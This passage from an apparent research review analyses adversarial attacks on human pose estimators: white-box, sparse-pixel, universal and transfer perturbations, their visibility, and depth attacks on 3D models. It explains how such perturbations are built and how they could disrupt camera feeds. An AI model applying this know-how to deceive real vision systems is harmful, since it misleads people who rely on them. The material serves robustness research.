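DeepPose and the hourglass networks differ in much more than their output, so for a closer comparison Shah and colleagues built heatmap models on the same base as their DeepPose, a ResNet (a standard image-recognition network). They replaced the part that regresses coordinates with layers that enlarge the features into heatmaps. After ten untargeted steps at ε = 8, the heatmap version had a relative PCKh of 17.3, compared with 6.8 for DeepPose.

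The comparison slightly favoured DeepPose. Its ResNet had learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs before it learned poses, while the heatmap version that scored 17.3 had no such pre-training. A second heatmap version, with ImageNet pre-training, was more robust and came close to DLCM's 21.6. When both models are pre-trained, the heatmap model keeps roughly three times as much of its clean score as the regression model. Shah and colleagues do not explain why pre-training helps. Its effect is about as large as the differences among the hourglass-based models, which is another reason to give little weight to their exact order.

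Heatmap models withstand this attack better, but it is less clear whether they are harder to attack in general. Shah and colleagues note that the heatmap loss follows PCKh less closely than the regression loss does, so part of the gap may arise because increasing the heatmap loss is a less effective way to lower PCKh.

The results at different step counts fit this reading. The gap between heatmaps and regression was wider after one step than after ten, and it had almost vanished after 100. If heatmaps gave real protection at this budget, some of the gap should have survived the longer attack. The 100-step test isn't conclusive, though, because all models look alike when their scores are close to zero. Heatmaps could still have a real advantage at smaller budgets, and the difference after ten steps matters to an attacker with little time per frame.

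A fairer test would attack each heatmap model with a loss that follows PCKh closely, such as Houdini, and compare the models at several budgets. Cisse and colleagues used Houdini only on an hourglass network, so their results include no regression model for comparison.

Chained prediction was the weakest of the heatmap models, so producing heatmaps does not guarantee robustness either. Its relative PCKh averages 8.3 across the eight types of joint, against 5.7 for DeepPose and between 16 and 22 for the four hourglass-based models. Shah and colleagues attribute this weakness to the chain, in which each joint's prediction depends on the joints before it, so an error in one spreads to the rest. The base network is unlikely to be the cause, because chained prediction uses a pre-trained ResNet much like the one in the most robust ResNet heatmap model.

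DLCM also relates joints to one another, but each of its joint-predicting hourglasses predicts all the joints at once. Using knowledge of the body may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the model finalizes one joint's position before predicting the next.

### The hips fail first and the neck last

Shah and colleagues also measured how vulnerable each type of joint was to iterative attacks. The figures below are averages over the six models, with left and right joints combined. A vulnerable joint has a low untargeted score and a high targeted score.

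| Joint | Untargeted: relative PCKh | Targeted: PCKh against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | 35.4 | 69.4 |
| Head | 23.6 | 52.0 |
| Shoulder | 20.0 | 68.9 |
| Elbow | 12.8 | 62.1 |
| Wrist | 12.2 | 51.5 |
| Knee | 5.5 | 63.6 |
| Ankle | 4.8 | 56.0 |
| Hip | 3.1 | 82.0 |

Under untargeted attacks, models almost completely fail to locate the hips, knees and ankles, while the neck's score falls to about a third of its clean value. Ankles are also harder to locate than heads on clean images, but relative PCKh corrects for this by comparing each joint's score under attack with its own clean score.

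The joint that fails first depends on the model's design. The hips fail first in all four hourglass-based models, but the ankles do worst in DeepPose, with a relative PCKh of 0.6 compared with 4.4 for the hips, and the knees do worst in chained prediction, with 2.1 compared with 3.5 for the hips. The average across models mostly reflects the hourglass design because four of the six use it. In all six models, the legs and hips are weak and the neck is the most stable joint.

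Shah and colleagues suggest that the way training images are cropped is responsible. The head appears in much the same place in most crops, while the limbs can be almost anywhere. A network trained on such crops learns a strong prior for the position of the head but not for joints such as the ankles, so its head predictions are harder to move.

The cropping explanation is plausible for the contrast between the head and the limbs, but it doesn't explain the hips. In a crop centred on the person, the hips usually lie near the middle, and their position should vary less than the wrists' position. If the explanation held, the hips should therefore be harder to displace, yet the wrists keep four times as much of their clean score. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by training the same network on crops that place the head at random.

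The order is different for targeted attacks. The hip is again the easiest joint to control, in all six models. But the neck, the hardest joint to displace in an untargeted attack, is on average the second easiest to move to a chosen place.

Distance may explain why the hips, neck and shoulders score high and the wrists and ankles score low. The target is a real pose from a similar crop, so its hips and neck probably lie fairly near the original ones, while a wrist may have to move across half the image. An untargeted attack has no such nearby target. Distance doesn't explain why the head scores only 52.0, since it moves little between crops.

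So the study's statement that the legs are the most vulnerable part of the body holds only for untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the trunk is easier to move to a chosen position than the ankles. Moving the trunk may be enough to change the skeleton's apparent posture, since the line from hips to neck largely determines whether a person appears upright or horizontal.

### Extra people and missing people

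All the results so far come from crops of one person. For images with several people, Shah and colleagues compared a bottom-up and a top-down system on the first 1,000 validation images of COCO. The bottom-up system was HigherHRNet, which groups joints by predicted tags. The top-down system combined the Faster R-CNN detector with the HRNet pose network. The two pose networks share a backbone, which makes the comparison closer.

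On clean images, the bottom-up system had an average precision of 63.0 and the top-down system 70.5. The table shows precision after ten untargeted steps as a percentage of the clean score. The images contain about 2.3 people on average.

| ε | Bottom-up: relative precision | Top-down: relative precision | Bottom-up: people reported per image | Top-down: people reported per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
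| No attack | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 119.0 | 12.3 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 209.4 | 11.2 |

At ε = 8, the bottom-up system reports 119 people per image because it treats every strong heatmap peak as a joint of some person. An attack that fills the nose heatmap with false peaks therefore produces many false people. In one example, both systems detected people in an image of giraffes where they had detected none before the attack.

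The top-down system looks much sturdier, especially at ε = 1, but it faced a less thorough attack. For the bottom-up system, Shah and colleagues attacked both the heatmaps and the tags that group joints into people. For the top-down system, they attacked only the detector, because the step that crops and resizes each person blocks the gradient. They left a combined attack to future work. The pose network received the altered image, but the perturbation wasn't designed to mislead it. The top-down figures are therefore a lower limit on the damage an attack could do.

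At ε = 8, the top-down system's precision falls by 93%, while the number of people it reports less than doubles. That increase is too small to explain the drop, so most of the loss must come from real people who no longer get a good box or a good skeleton.

Mroczek and Kepski separated the detector's errors from the pose network's in their black-box attack on sports videos. They tested two top-down heatmap systems, one built on ResNet-50 and one on MobileNetV2, a lighter network. They scored each system in full, then with boxes the detector produced on the clean frames, and finally with the true boxes from the dataset.

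| System | OKS drop, full system | OKS drop, boxes from clean frames | OKS drop, true boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.071 |

Restoring the boxes from the clean frames removes about 60% of the damage to the ResNet-50 system and about 40% of the damage to the MobileNetV2 system, so the detector can fail first in a top-down system. Here the detector lost the person in more frames, the opposite of its failure in the COCO experiment. The average rose from 4.9 to 16.3 frames per video with ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 with MobileNetV2.

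These drops are small compared with the near-total failures in the white-box experiments, as expected when the attacker sees only the final keypoints. They are still larger than the drops random noise causes. With the same perturbation budget, mean OKS for the ResNet-50 system fell from 0.736 to 0.605 under attack and to 0.692 under random noise.

### Tests on newer pose estimators

The designs that Shah and colleagues compared date from 2014 to 2020, and few attack studies cover later ones. *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested HigherHRNet again, along with two newer models. DEKR (2021) is a bottom-up model that regresses keypoint positions. ViTPose (2022) finds the joints in image crops that each show one person, and it uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

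One of the attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like the iterative gradient sign method but starts from a random point near the original image. It ran for ten steps on COCO validation images, with a nominal limit of 16 brightness levels.

| Model | Average precision, clean | Average precision, attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HigherHRNet | 0.671 | 0.463 | 69% |
| DEKR | 0.680 | 0.535 | 79% |
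| ViTPose | 0.693 | 0.445 | 64% |

Here the regression model, DEKR, holds up best and the newest model does worst, but both results are less informative than they look. The loss that Liu and colleagues describe measures changes in the heatmaps, so if they also used it for DEKR, it didn't target the positions that DEKR regresses.

The ViTPose figure is also hard to compare with the others. For this model, Liu and colleagues altered only the crops that contain people and measured image quality on those crops. Their quality scores imply a typical change of about 37 brightness levels per pixel value for ViTPose, compared with about 16 for the other two models. ViTPose may have done worse only because the perturbation was stronger. The experiment shows that transformers are not immune, but it can't show that they are more fragile than older networks.

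Both studies tested HigherHRNet, with very different results. After a ten-step attack at ε = 16, the model kept 0.4% of its clean precision in Shah and colleagues' study and 69% in Liu and colleagues' study. The first study used 1,000 images and the second used the full validation set, but that can't account for such a large difference.

Shah and colleagues also attacked the tags that group the joints. Liu and colleagues list a step size of 16/200 and a limit of 16/255 on the total change. If both values are on the same scale, the first step already reaches the limit, and later steps are too large to make fine adjustments. In that case, all three models in the table are probably weaker than their scores suggest.

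The same experiment gives some evidence that models fail first on smaller people. COCO scores medium-sized and large people separately, and all three models did worse on the medium-sized ones. ViTPose kept 56% of its precision on medium-sized people and 72% on large ones, and DEKR kept 71% and 87%. Part of this gap comes from OKS, which is stricter for smaller people.

Mroczek and Kepski also attacked two sizes of YOLO-Pose, the single-stage model from 2022, lowering mean OKS by 0.115 for the small version and 0.080 for the medium one. Both drops are smaller than those of the two full top-down systems. But when the ResNet-50 system receives the true boxes, it drops by only 0.041. YOLO-Pose seems to do better than the full top-down systems in this test because it has no separate detector to attack, and its keypoint predictions are not clearly more robust.

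The evidence for YOLOv8n-pose, a small model from a later YOLO generation, is an illustration in *Attack Anything* (2024). It shows a perturbed background disrupting the model's output in a simulated scene, with the person left unaltered.

*PoseBench* (2024) evaluated far more models than the adversarial studies did, testing 60 pose estimators under corruptions that occur in real use. But a model that copes with blur or bad lighting may still fail against a perturbation computed to mislead it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mroczek and Kepski attacked RTMPose, a fast top-down estimator, or Sapiens, a family of large transformers trained on images of people. Mroczek and Kepski cite two further attack methods from 2026, a white-box attack guided by OKS and one that aims to produce perturbations that transfer between models.

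## How visible is the change to a person?

At ε = 8, ten steps of an untargeted attack cut the score of every single-person model that Shah and colleagues studied to less than a quarter of its clean value. Papers on such attacks often call the changes imperceptible without testing this on people, but Shah and colleagues did run a small test.

### A user study with 36 people

Thirty-six people viewed 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the altered version on the right. They graded each pair 1 for no visible difference, 2 for a visible difference that did not annoy them, and 3 for one that did. The protocol came from *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). The smallest ε was 1 because a screen shows only whole brightness levels and would round off anything smaller.

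Shah and colleagues converted the grades to probabilities by assuming that the grades were normally distributed, with a mean and variance they estimated separately for each ε.

| ε | Mean grade | Estimated chance of noticing | Estimated chance of annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48% | 10% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 78% | 25% |
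| 32 | 2.86 | 98% | 37% |

By these estimates, a viewer who sees both images side by side has about an even chance of noticing an attack at ε = 8 and a one in ten chance of being annoyed by it.

The real figures are probably higher. The published percentages match the parts of a normal curve above cut-offs of 2 (noticed) and 3 (annoying). A grade of exactly 2 already means that the participant saw a difference, and 3 was the highest grade available.

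The actual shares can be worked out roughly from the same numbers. At ε = 8, the published percentages imply a variance of about 0.64. If $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of grades 2 and 3, the mean and variance require

$$p_2+2p_3=0.96,\qquad p_2+4p_3=0.96^2+0.64\approx 1.56,$$

which gives $p_3\approx 0.30$ and $p_2\approx 0.36$. About two thirds of the grades would then report a visible difference, and about 30% an annoying one. The same calculation gives 39% and 5% at ε = 4, and 88% and 66% at ε = 16. "Seldom annoying" is a fair description of ε = 4 but a doubtful one of ε = 8.

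The sample is also small. If the 31 pairs were spread evenly over the six values of ε, each value had about five. Shah and colleagues don't mention including pairs of identical images, which would have shown how often people claim to see a difference when there is none.

The researchers conclude that the attacks do not interfere with human performance, but the study did not test this, because participants only graded differences and never had to locate a joint or name a posture. The conclusion is still plausible, at least at ε = 8, since someone who notices faint grain in a photograph can usually still see where the person's wrists are.

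Some attacks succeed with much smaller changes. HigherHRNet lost half of its precision at ε = 0.25, a change too small to store in an ordinary image file, which uses whole-number pixel values. The untargeted Houdini attack probably needed a typical change of only about one brightness level. Shah and colleagues give their main results for universal perturbations at ε = 16, a much larger change that most people would notice with the original and altered images side by side.

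### Why ε, PSNR and SSIM can disagree

User studies take time, so most researchers compute a measure of visibility instead. While the budget ε limits only the largest change, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, averages the changes over the whole image. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel value. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Three very different changes can have the same PSNR:

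| Change | Largest change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value changes by 8 | 8 | 30.1 dB |
| 3.8% of the pixels change by 41 | 41 | 30.1 dB |
| One pixel in a thousand changes by 253 | 253 | 30.1 dB |

The first might look like faint grain and the last like scattered black and white specks, and PSNR cannot tell them apart.

Structural similarity, SSIM, compares small patches of the two images. For a patch $x$ of the original and the same patch $y$ of the altered image, it is

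$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are usually 6.5 and 58.5 on this pixel scale. An image's score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

Suppose an attacker adds random noise of +8 or −8 to every pixel value. SSIM falls to about 0.48 on a perfectly smooth wall, where the original variance is 0, but only to about 0.97 on patterned clothing with a variance of 900. If the attacker instead brightens the wall evenly by 8 levels, from 120 to 128, SSIM is about 0.998. All three changes have the same ε and the same PSNR.

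People also miss more changes in busy areas of an image than in smooth ones, an effect called contrast masking, so SSIM comes closer to human judgement here than PSNR does. Liu and colleagues caution that SSIM works poorly for distortions that don't affect edges or textures. They add a third measure, LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network extracts from the two images, but acknowledge that none of the three fully represents what people see.

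Mroczek and Kepski describe their perturbations of sports videos as visually limited. The altered videos have a PSNR between 29.3 and 30.5 dB, a typical change of about 8 brightness levels, and an SSIM of only 0.68 to 0.71. Viewers comparing single frames side by side would probably notice many of these changes. They might judge the moving video differently, but PSNR and SSIM are computed frame by frame and do not measure flicker between frames.

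### Attacks that change few pixels

The gradient sign methods alter almost every pixel, including those in smooth areas where noise is easiest to see. An attacker can instead limit how many pixels change and allow each of them to change more. Liu and colleagues look for a perturbation $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which is 1 for the pixels to alter and 0 for the rest:

$$\max_{m,\delta}\ J(x+m\odot\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\eta,\quad \sum_i m_i\le\zeta.$$

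The loss $J$ measures how far the heatmaps have moved, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\eta$ limits the change to each pixel, and $\zeta$ limits the number of altered pixels. A 512 × 512 image has too many possible sets of pixels to find the best one exactly, so the attack alternates between two simpler steps.

1. *Refining the strength.* With the mask fixed, a PGD step changes the selected pixels in the direction that moves the heatmaps farthest from those of the clean image.
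2. *Selecting the pixels.* With the perturbation fixed, the attack scores every pixel and keeps only the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.

The score for pixel $i$ combines the damage it can do with how well its surroundings hide a change:

$$GV_i=a\cdot g(|\nabla_i|)+b\cdot g(\sigma_i^2).$$

Here $\nabla_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance in the surrounding 5 × 5 block, and $g$ rescales both to between 0 and 1. The second term is the perceptual constraint, which is based on contrast masking. A larger $b$ moves the changes into busy areas such as foliage, even if changing other pixels would harm the prediction more.

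Liu and colleagues conclude that altering about 4% of the pixels is enough for an effective attack. They tested this by altering 10,000 of the 262,144 pixels in each image, or 3.8%.

| Model | Average precision, clean | 3.8% of pixels altered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HigherHRNet | 0.671 | 0.605 | 90% |
| DEKR | 0.680 | 0.618 | 91% |
| ViTPose | 0.693 | 0.620 | 89% |

A loss of about a tenth is far less severe than the near-total failures in the other white-box experiments. But HigherHRNet predicts a wrong pose or misses joints in some of the example images, so an attack with a modest average effect can still cause serious errors on individual images.

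The altered pixels can also change by a nominal limit of 160 brightness levels, compared with 16 for the attacks on the whole image. By the usual definition of ε, this is a very strong attack, even though it leaves 96% of the image unchanged.

More pixels do more damage and are easier to see, as the results for HigherHRNet show:

| Pixels altered | Average precision | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
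| 0.38% | 0.645 | 0.950 | 32.2 dB |
| 3.8% | 0.605 | 0.928 | 31.3 dB |
| 38% | 0.537 | 0.754 | 27.2 dB |
| Whole image (PGD) | 0.463 | 0.559 | 24.0 dB |

Altering ten times as many pixels by the same amount should lower PSNR by 10 dB, but it falls by less than 1 dB between the first two rows of the table. Some of the measured difference between the original and altered images probably comes from another step, such as resizing. If so, the perturbation itself is less visible than these scores suggest.

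The headline results match the setting $a=1$, $b=0$, which ignores the variance term, so the perceptual constraint played no part in them. Whatever invisibility the attack achieved came from changing only a small number of pixels. The opposite setting selects pixels by variance alone, which hides the changes in busy areas. It raised SSIM from 0.928 to 0.950, but HigherHRNet's average precision fell only to 0.642, which means the attack lost more than half of its effect.

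Liu and colleagues also ran the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. On HigherHRNet, it was about as well hidden as the local attack (SSIM 0.934), but it lowered average precision only to 0.651.

The choice of measure matters a great deal in a comparison with the sports videos. The local attack on HigherHRNet has a PSNR only 1 to 2 dB higher than the perturbations of Mroczek and Kepski, but its SSIM is 0.93, compared with 0.68 to 0.71 for theirs, probably because theirs cover the whole frame, including smooth areas. Neither study checked its measurements against human viewers.

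Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Local Adversarial Attacks on Human Pose Estimation*, run a trial attack to find the critical regions, then perturb only those. They report success rates 15.4% higher than the iterative gradient sign method and 2.8% higher than Carlini and Wagner's attack. Jiang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial learning for coordinate regression through k-layer penetrating representation*, select a very small set of pixels by how strongly each correlates with the features in one of the network's hidden layers. They can attack 2D and 3D pose estimators that contain a step gradients cannot pass through by disturbing those features.

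An attacker can also restrict the perturbation to the people in the image. On COCO images, an attack of this kind reduced the mean average precision of OpenPose, a widely used bottom-up system, to 6.3%. Restricting the change to people doesn't necessarily hide it, because viewers tend to look at the people first. *Generating Imperceptible Perturbations to Attack Human Pose Estimation Networks* (Mu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the OKS-guided white-box attack, which is also meant to be invisible.

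### When nobody has the original

PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the user study all compare the altered image with the original. Someone who watches a camera feed or receives a photograph usually has only one version. They may miss a change that is obvious side by side, or notice some grain and blame the camera. But a few bright specks can look suspicious even without a comparison.

The evidence on this comes from image classification. *SCOOTER* (2025) asked people to judge whether single images were real or modified, and compared their ratings with 15 measures that compare an image with its original. Even for the best measure, TOPIQ, the correlation with people's ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, and it was slightly negative for one attack that changes colours. The attacks recolour or regenerate parts of an image, so the figures may not carry over to small pixel noise, but they are still a reason not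 to treat a high SSIM as proof that an image looks genuine.

People sometimes miss local changes even when they compare the clean and altered images directly. In a test for *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning looked at pairs of clean and altered images. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of the pairs with an ordinary adversarial patch, but in only 4.2% of those with a patch optimised to blend in.

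A similar test for pose estimation could borrow the survey design from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). Participants first see examples of clean and perturbed images, then judge 50 images one at a time. These are ten pictures, each shown clean and with ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. The clean versions show how often people mistake an unaltered image for a perturbed one, which the study by Shah and colleagues could not measure. Participants can still compare versions from memory because each picture appears five times. A stricter test would show each person only one version of each picture.

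If the attacker alters the skeleton data directly, there is no picture to inspect, and a person can see the change only as unnatural movement. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*.

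## Can one perturbation work on many images and on unseen models?

The attacks described so far compute a perturbation for one image or adapt it from frame to frame in a video. A universal perturbation is a pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that such patterns can fool image classifiers, and Shah and colleagues tested them on the six single-person pose estimators from their MPII comparison.

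### How the pattern builds up

Shah and colleagues adapted a method from attacks on semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel by what it shows. The method goes through the training images in batches of 16 and adds a small step to the perturbation $u$ for each batch:

$$u \leftarrow u+\delta\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i),y_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the batch, $y_i$ is the correct output and δ is the step size, set to ε/200. Rescaling keeps every entry of $u$ within ε. The researchers used an ε of 8 or 16, because smaller values hindered learning and larger ones made the perturbation too visible.

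The formula as printed takes the gradient at the unaltered images. An attacker would normally add the current $u$ to them first, because a heatmap network's squared-error loss has almost no gradient on an image the network already gets right.

Because each step is small, a large change to a pixel value builds up only if it harms the prediction on many photographs. At ε = 16, each step changes a pixel value by 0.08 brightness levels, and the 25,925 training samples make about 1,620 batches. If half of the batches raise a pixel value and half lower it, the steps mostly cancel, and one full pass typically moves the value by about 3 levels. If 60% of the batches raise it, the value reaches the limit of 16 after about 1,000 batches.

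One pass over the training set takes about as much computation as running a hundred-step attack on each of 260 frames, or ten seconds of video. After that, the attacker only has to add $u$ to each new frame, which removes the main obstacle to altering a live camera feed.

### The effect on new photographs

At ε = 16, the universal perturbations lowered PCKh on average to 6.4% of its clean value on the training images and to 9.9% on validation images not used to compute them. On the validation images, relative PCKh ranged from 2.8% for DeepPose, the direct regression model, to 15.7% for the hourglass network with two stacks.

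The attack also works with far fewer photographs. With a tenth of the training set, about 2,500 images, the average relative PCKh was 18, nearly twice the score with the full set, but the networks still lost more than four fifths of their accuracy.

Shah and colleagues compare the 9.9% with about 8% for image-specific iterative attacks at the same ε, and conclude that universal perturbations do similar damage with much less computation. The comparison holds only for short attacks, since an image-specific attack with 100 iterations did more damage at half the ε.

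"Universal" here means that one perturbation works across different people, clothes and backgrounds in similarly framed images. Every image was a crop with the person near the middle, and the perturbation always covered the whole crop. Someone who adds the pattern to a whole camera frame doesn't control how the system later crops and resizes it, so its effect could be weaker.

### Limbs in the noise

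Shah and colleagues made the ε = 8 perturbations visible by stretching them to the full brightness range. The patterns for the heatmap networks contain shapes all over the image that look like body parts, mostly arms and legs but also some heads and shoulders.

In examples from the attention hourglass and DLCM, each network locates the joints correctly on several photographs. Adding the perturbation makes it predict much the same wrong pose on all of them, and that pose resembles a figure in the middle of the perturbation. The attack was untargeted, so the loss did not specify a pose.

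A likely explanation is that a faint limb is an efficient way to create a false peak in a heatmap. The people in the training photographs differ in position and posture, so a pattern that works against only one of them tends to cancel out as the perturbation accumulates. A faint limb in a fixed place can work against many of them, and it creates its false peak in the same place each time, which would explain why the skeletons become alike.

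This suggests that the networks rely on the shapes of body parts, but respond to them even when their contrast is only a few brightness levels. They also seem to give too little weight to whether the shapes belong to a visible person. A mirrored universal perturbation does as much harm as the original, which fits this account because a mirrored arm still looks like an arm.

However, the evidence is visual, and people readily see figures in noise. Shah and colleagues also say that the predicted skeletons often become similar, but they give examples and don't measure how often this happens. This claim would be easier to test, by computing PCKh between the predictions on different attacked photographs and comparing it with the same score for clean photographs.

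Unlike the others, DeepPose's universal perturbation shows no body parts, although it does more damage to its own network than any of the others. Shah and colleagues suggest that the loss function may be responsible, since DeepPose regresses coordinates directly while heatmap networks search the image for each joint. An attacker can push DeepPose's coordinates away from the truth without creating a heatmap peak, so the pattern need not resemble a limb.

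In this study, chained prediction and DeepPose both use a 34-layer ResNet as their base network, but only chained prediction produces heatmaps. Shah and colleagues name only DeepPose as lacking the body-like patterns, so the type of output is a more likely cause than the base network, although two models are too few to be sure.

### From one network to another

A universal perturbation can also work on a network other than the one used to create it. The attacker then doesn't need the target network or the image in advance, a setting that Shah and colleagues call doubly black-box. The attack also requires no queries to the target network, unlike the OKS-guided search by Mroczek and Kepski.

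The table shows relative PCKh on the MPII validation images at ε = 16, rounded to whole numbers. Each column is the network the attacker used to compute the perturbation (the source), and each row is the network under attack (the target).

| Target | Hourglass, eight stacks | Attention hourglass | DLCM | Hourglass, two stacks | Chained prediction | DeepPose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourglass, eight stacks | 9 | 53 | 57 | 68 | 63 | 87 |
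| Attention hourglass | 42 | 11 | 58 | 72 | 68 | 85 |
| DLCM | 47 | 60 | 13 | 74 | 67 | 85 |
| Hourglass, two stacks | 52 | 75 | 70 | 16 | 52 | 89 |
| Chained prediction | 78 | 83 | 81 | 78 | 11 | 75 |
| DeepPose | 74 | 75 | 75 | 76 | 42 | 3 |

A perturbation computed on the eight-stack hourglass leaves the attention hourglass, which the attacker never used, with 42% of its clean PCKh. But a perturbation computed on DeepPose still leaves the eight-stack hourglass with 87% of its clean PCKh.

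The linear approximation from the first section shows why a perturbation can transfer between models. A perturbation that follows the signs of the source model's gradient increases the target model's loss at pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign and decreases it where the signs differ. If all gradient entries are about equally large and 60% of the signs agree, the increases exceed the decreases by 20% of the total, so the perturbation has a fifth of the effect of a direct attack. For the 196,608 values of an hourglass network's input, that is still almost 90 times the effect of random noise of the same strength.

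Any two networks that learned the same task from the same photographs are likely to agree to some extent. Shah and colleagues take transfer as a sign that different networks rely on similar low-level details of the image. Networks with similar layers probably rely on more of the same details. The eight-stack column is consistent with this, since its perturbation leaves the three other hourglass-based networks with 42% to 52% of their clean scores, but chained prediction and DeepPose with 78% and 74%.

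Shah and colleagues report an average loss of 30 to 40% when the attacker knows neither the target network nor the image. The average loss is 33% across all targets, ranging from 22% for chained prediction to 38% for the attention hourglass. They conclude that even this attacker can easily make pose estimators useless, which overstates the result. A network with a clean PCKh of 90 would still score about 60 after an average attack, though the strongest pairing in the table would reduce it to about 38.

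The results also assume that the attacker has images from the same dataset as the target. All the perturbations come from MPII training images and all the tests use MPII validation images, so an "unknown image" is a new image from that dataset. The table has no row for random noise, which makes the weakest entries hard to interpret. A drop to a relative PCKh of 89 may be little more than random noise would cause.

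### Similar design is only part of the explanation

Chained prediction and DeepPose share a base network, but perturbations transfer well between them in only one direction. The perturbation from chained prediction lowers DeepPose to 42, far lower than any other transferred perturbation does, while the perturbation from DeepPose leaves chained prediction at 75.

The perturbation made on DeepPose transfers poorly to every target network, leaving them with 84% of their clean PCKh on average. This is consistent with how the perturbation looks. A pattern resembling a faint arm can create a false peak in many heatmap networks, but one that shifts DeepPose's coordinates without resembling a body part has no obvious effect on them. This doesn't explain why the body-like pattern from chained prediction also works so well on DeepPose, though their shared base network may.

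Perturbations made on chained prediction harm the two-stack hourglass as much as those made on the eight-stack hourglass, even though the two hourglass networks are much more alike. Shah and colleagues trained the two-stack hourglass, chained prediction and DeepPose themselves and used released versions of the other three networks. Some shared detail of training might have made their own networks more alike, but perturbations made on the two-stack hourglass don't transfer especially well to chained prediction or DeepPose.

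Robustness against a direct attack also does not reliably predict robustness against transfer. Chained prediction and DeepPose were the weakest networks in the white-box comparison, yet they keep the largest shares of their clean scores under transferred perturbations, 78% and 69% on average. Much of this is because four of the six networks are hourglass-based, so most of the perturbations come from designs unlike these two. The ranking could have been different if the study had included more ResNet-based estimators.

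An attacker's choice of source network matters more than these averages suggest. Perturbations from the eight-stack hourglass and from chained prediction each leave the other five networks with about 58% of their clean PCKh, compared with 74% for those from the two-stack hourglass. Depth appears to help, since perturbations from the eight-stack hourglass transfer better than those from the two-stack version to every target the two share.

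### Attacks designed to transfer

A perturbation that does more damage to the network it was computed on doesn't necessarily do more damage to other networks. Shah and colleagues also computed universal perturbations against the outputs of all the hourglasses in a network, instead of only the last. For the two-stack network, this improved transfer to every other target, and the eight-stack network's relative PCKh under attack fell from 68 to 53. For the eight-stack network, it lowered the network's own relative PCKh from 8.9 to 5.9 but made the perturbation less effective against four of the five other targets, though only slightly for DLCM. The stronger attack apparently relied partly on weaknesses specific to the eight-stack network.

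Attacks on other vision models have a similar problem. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *RaPA* that adversarial examples from existing methods rely heavily on a small subset of the parameters in the attacker's own model, which limits their transfer to unseen models. They prune parameters at random during the attack so that the perturbation can't depend on any particular few. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* uses pruning to turn one network into a varied set of networks. Attacking several models at once is known to improve transfer, and the pruned copies provide some of that variety without requiring more models. Both papers are about targeted attacks, which are harder to transfer than untargeted ones.

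The transfer attack on pose estimators that Mroczek and Kepski cite comes from *Transferable adversarial attacks on human pose estimation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Information Sciences* and subtitled "a regularization and pruning framework".

A universal perturbation has also transferred to YOLOv8n-pose, a newer estimator than the six in the table. In *Attack Anything*, a background pattern originally made to attack other models caused it to misplace joints. This is a single illustration, so it doesn't show how often such transfer happens. Shah and colleagues made the perturbations in their table without pruning or similar techniques, so an attacker who uses such techniques today might cause more than the average loss of a third.

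## Are models that reconstruct the whole body in 3D also vulnerable?

An attacker targeting a 3D pose estimator can change only a joint's depth, which a single photograph barely constrains, whereas an attack on a 2D estimator has to move the joint across the image. Suppose a forearm is 25 cm long but looks only 15 cm long from the camera's viewpoint. Ignoring perspective, the wrist must be √(25² − 15²) = 20 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 20 cm farther away. Both positions look the same in the picture, but picking the wrong one misplaces the wrist by 40 cm. Every bone that tilts towards or away from the camera has two such solutions, so 12 tilted bones allow 2¹² = 4,096 skeletons with identical 2D joints. The network has to choose between them using shading, overlapping limbs and the postures in its training data.

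### Attacking only the depth

Shah and colleagues attacked only the depth-regression branch of their 3D model, using ten untargeted steps at ε = 8. The mean joint error rose from 60 to 360 millimetres, which is within the 300 to 400 millimetre range of a network with random weights.

They attribute the collapse to direct regression, which they had already found to be weak in 2D, and recommend moving away from 3D methods that rely on it. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it tests only one model at one budget and includes no 3D heatmap model for comparison. A few joints with wildly wrong depths could also account for much of the rise in the mean.

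If the 2D joints stay in place during such an attack, the skeleton still fits the person when software draws it over the camera image, and the error would be visible only from the side. Shah and colleagues do not report whether the 2D joints moved.

### From a skeleton to a body surface

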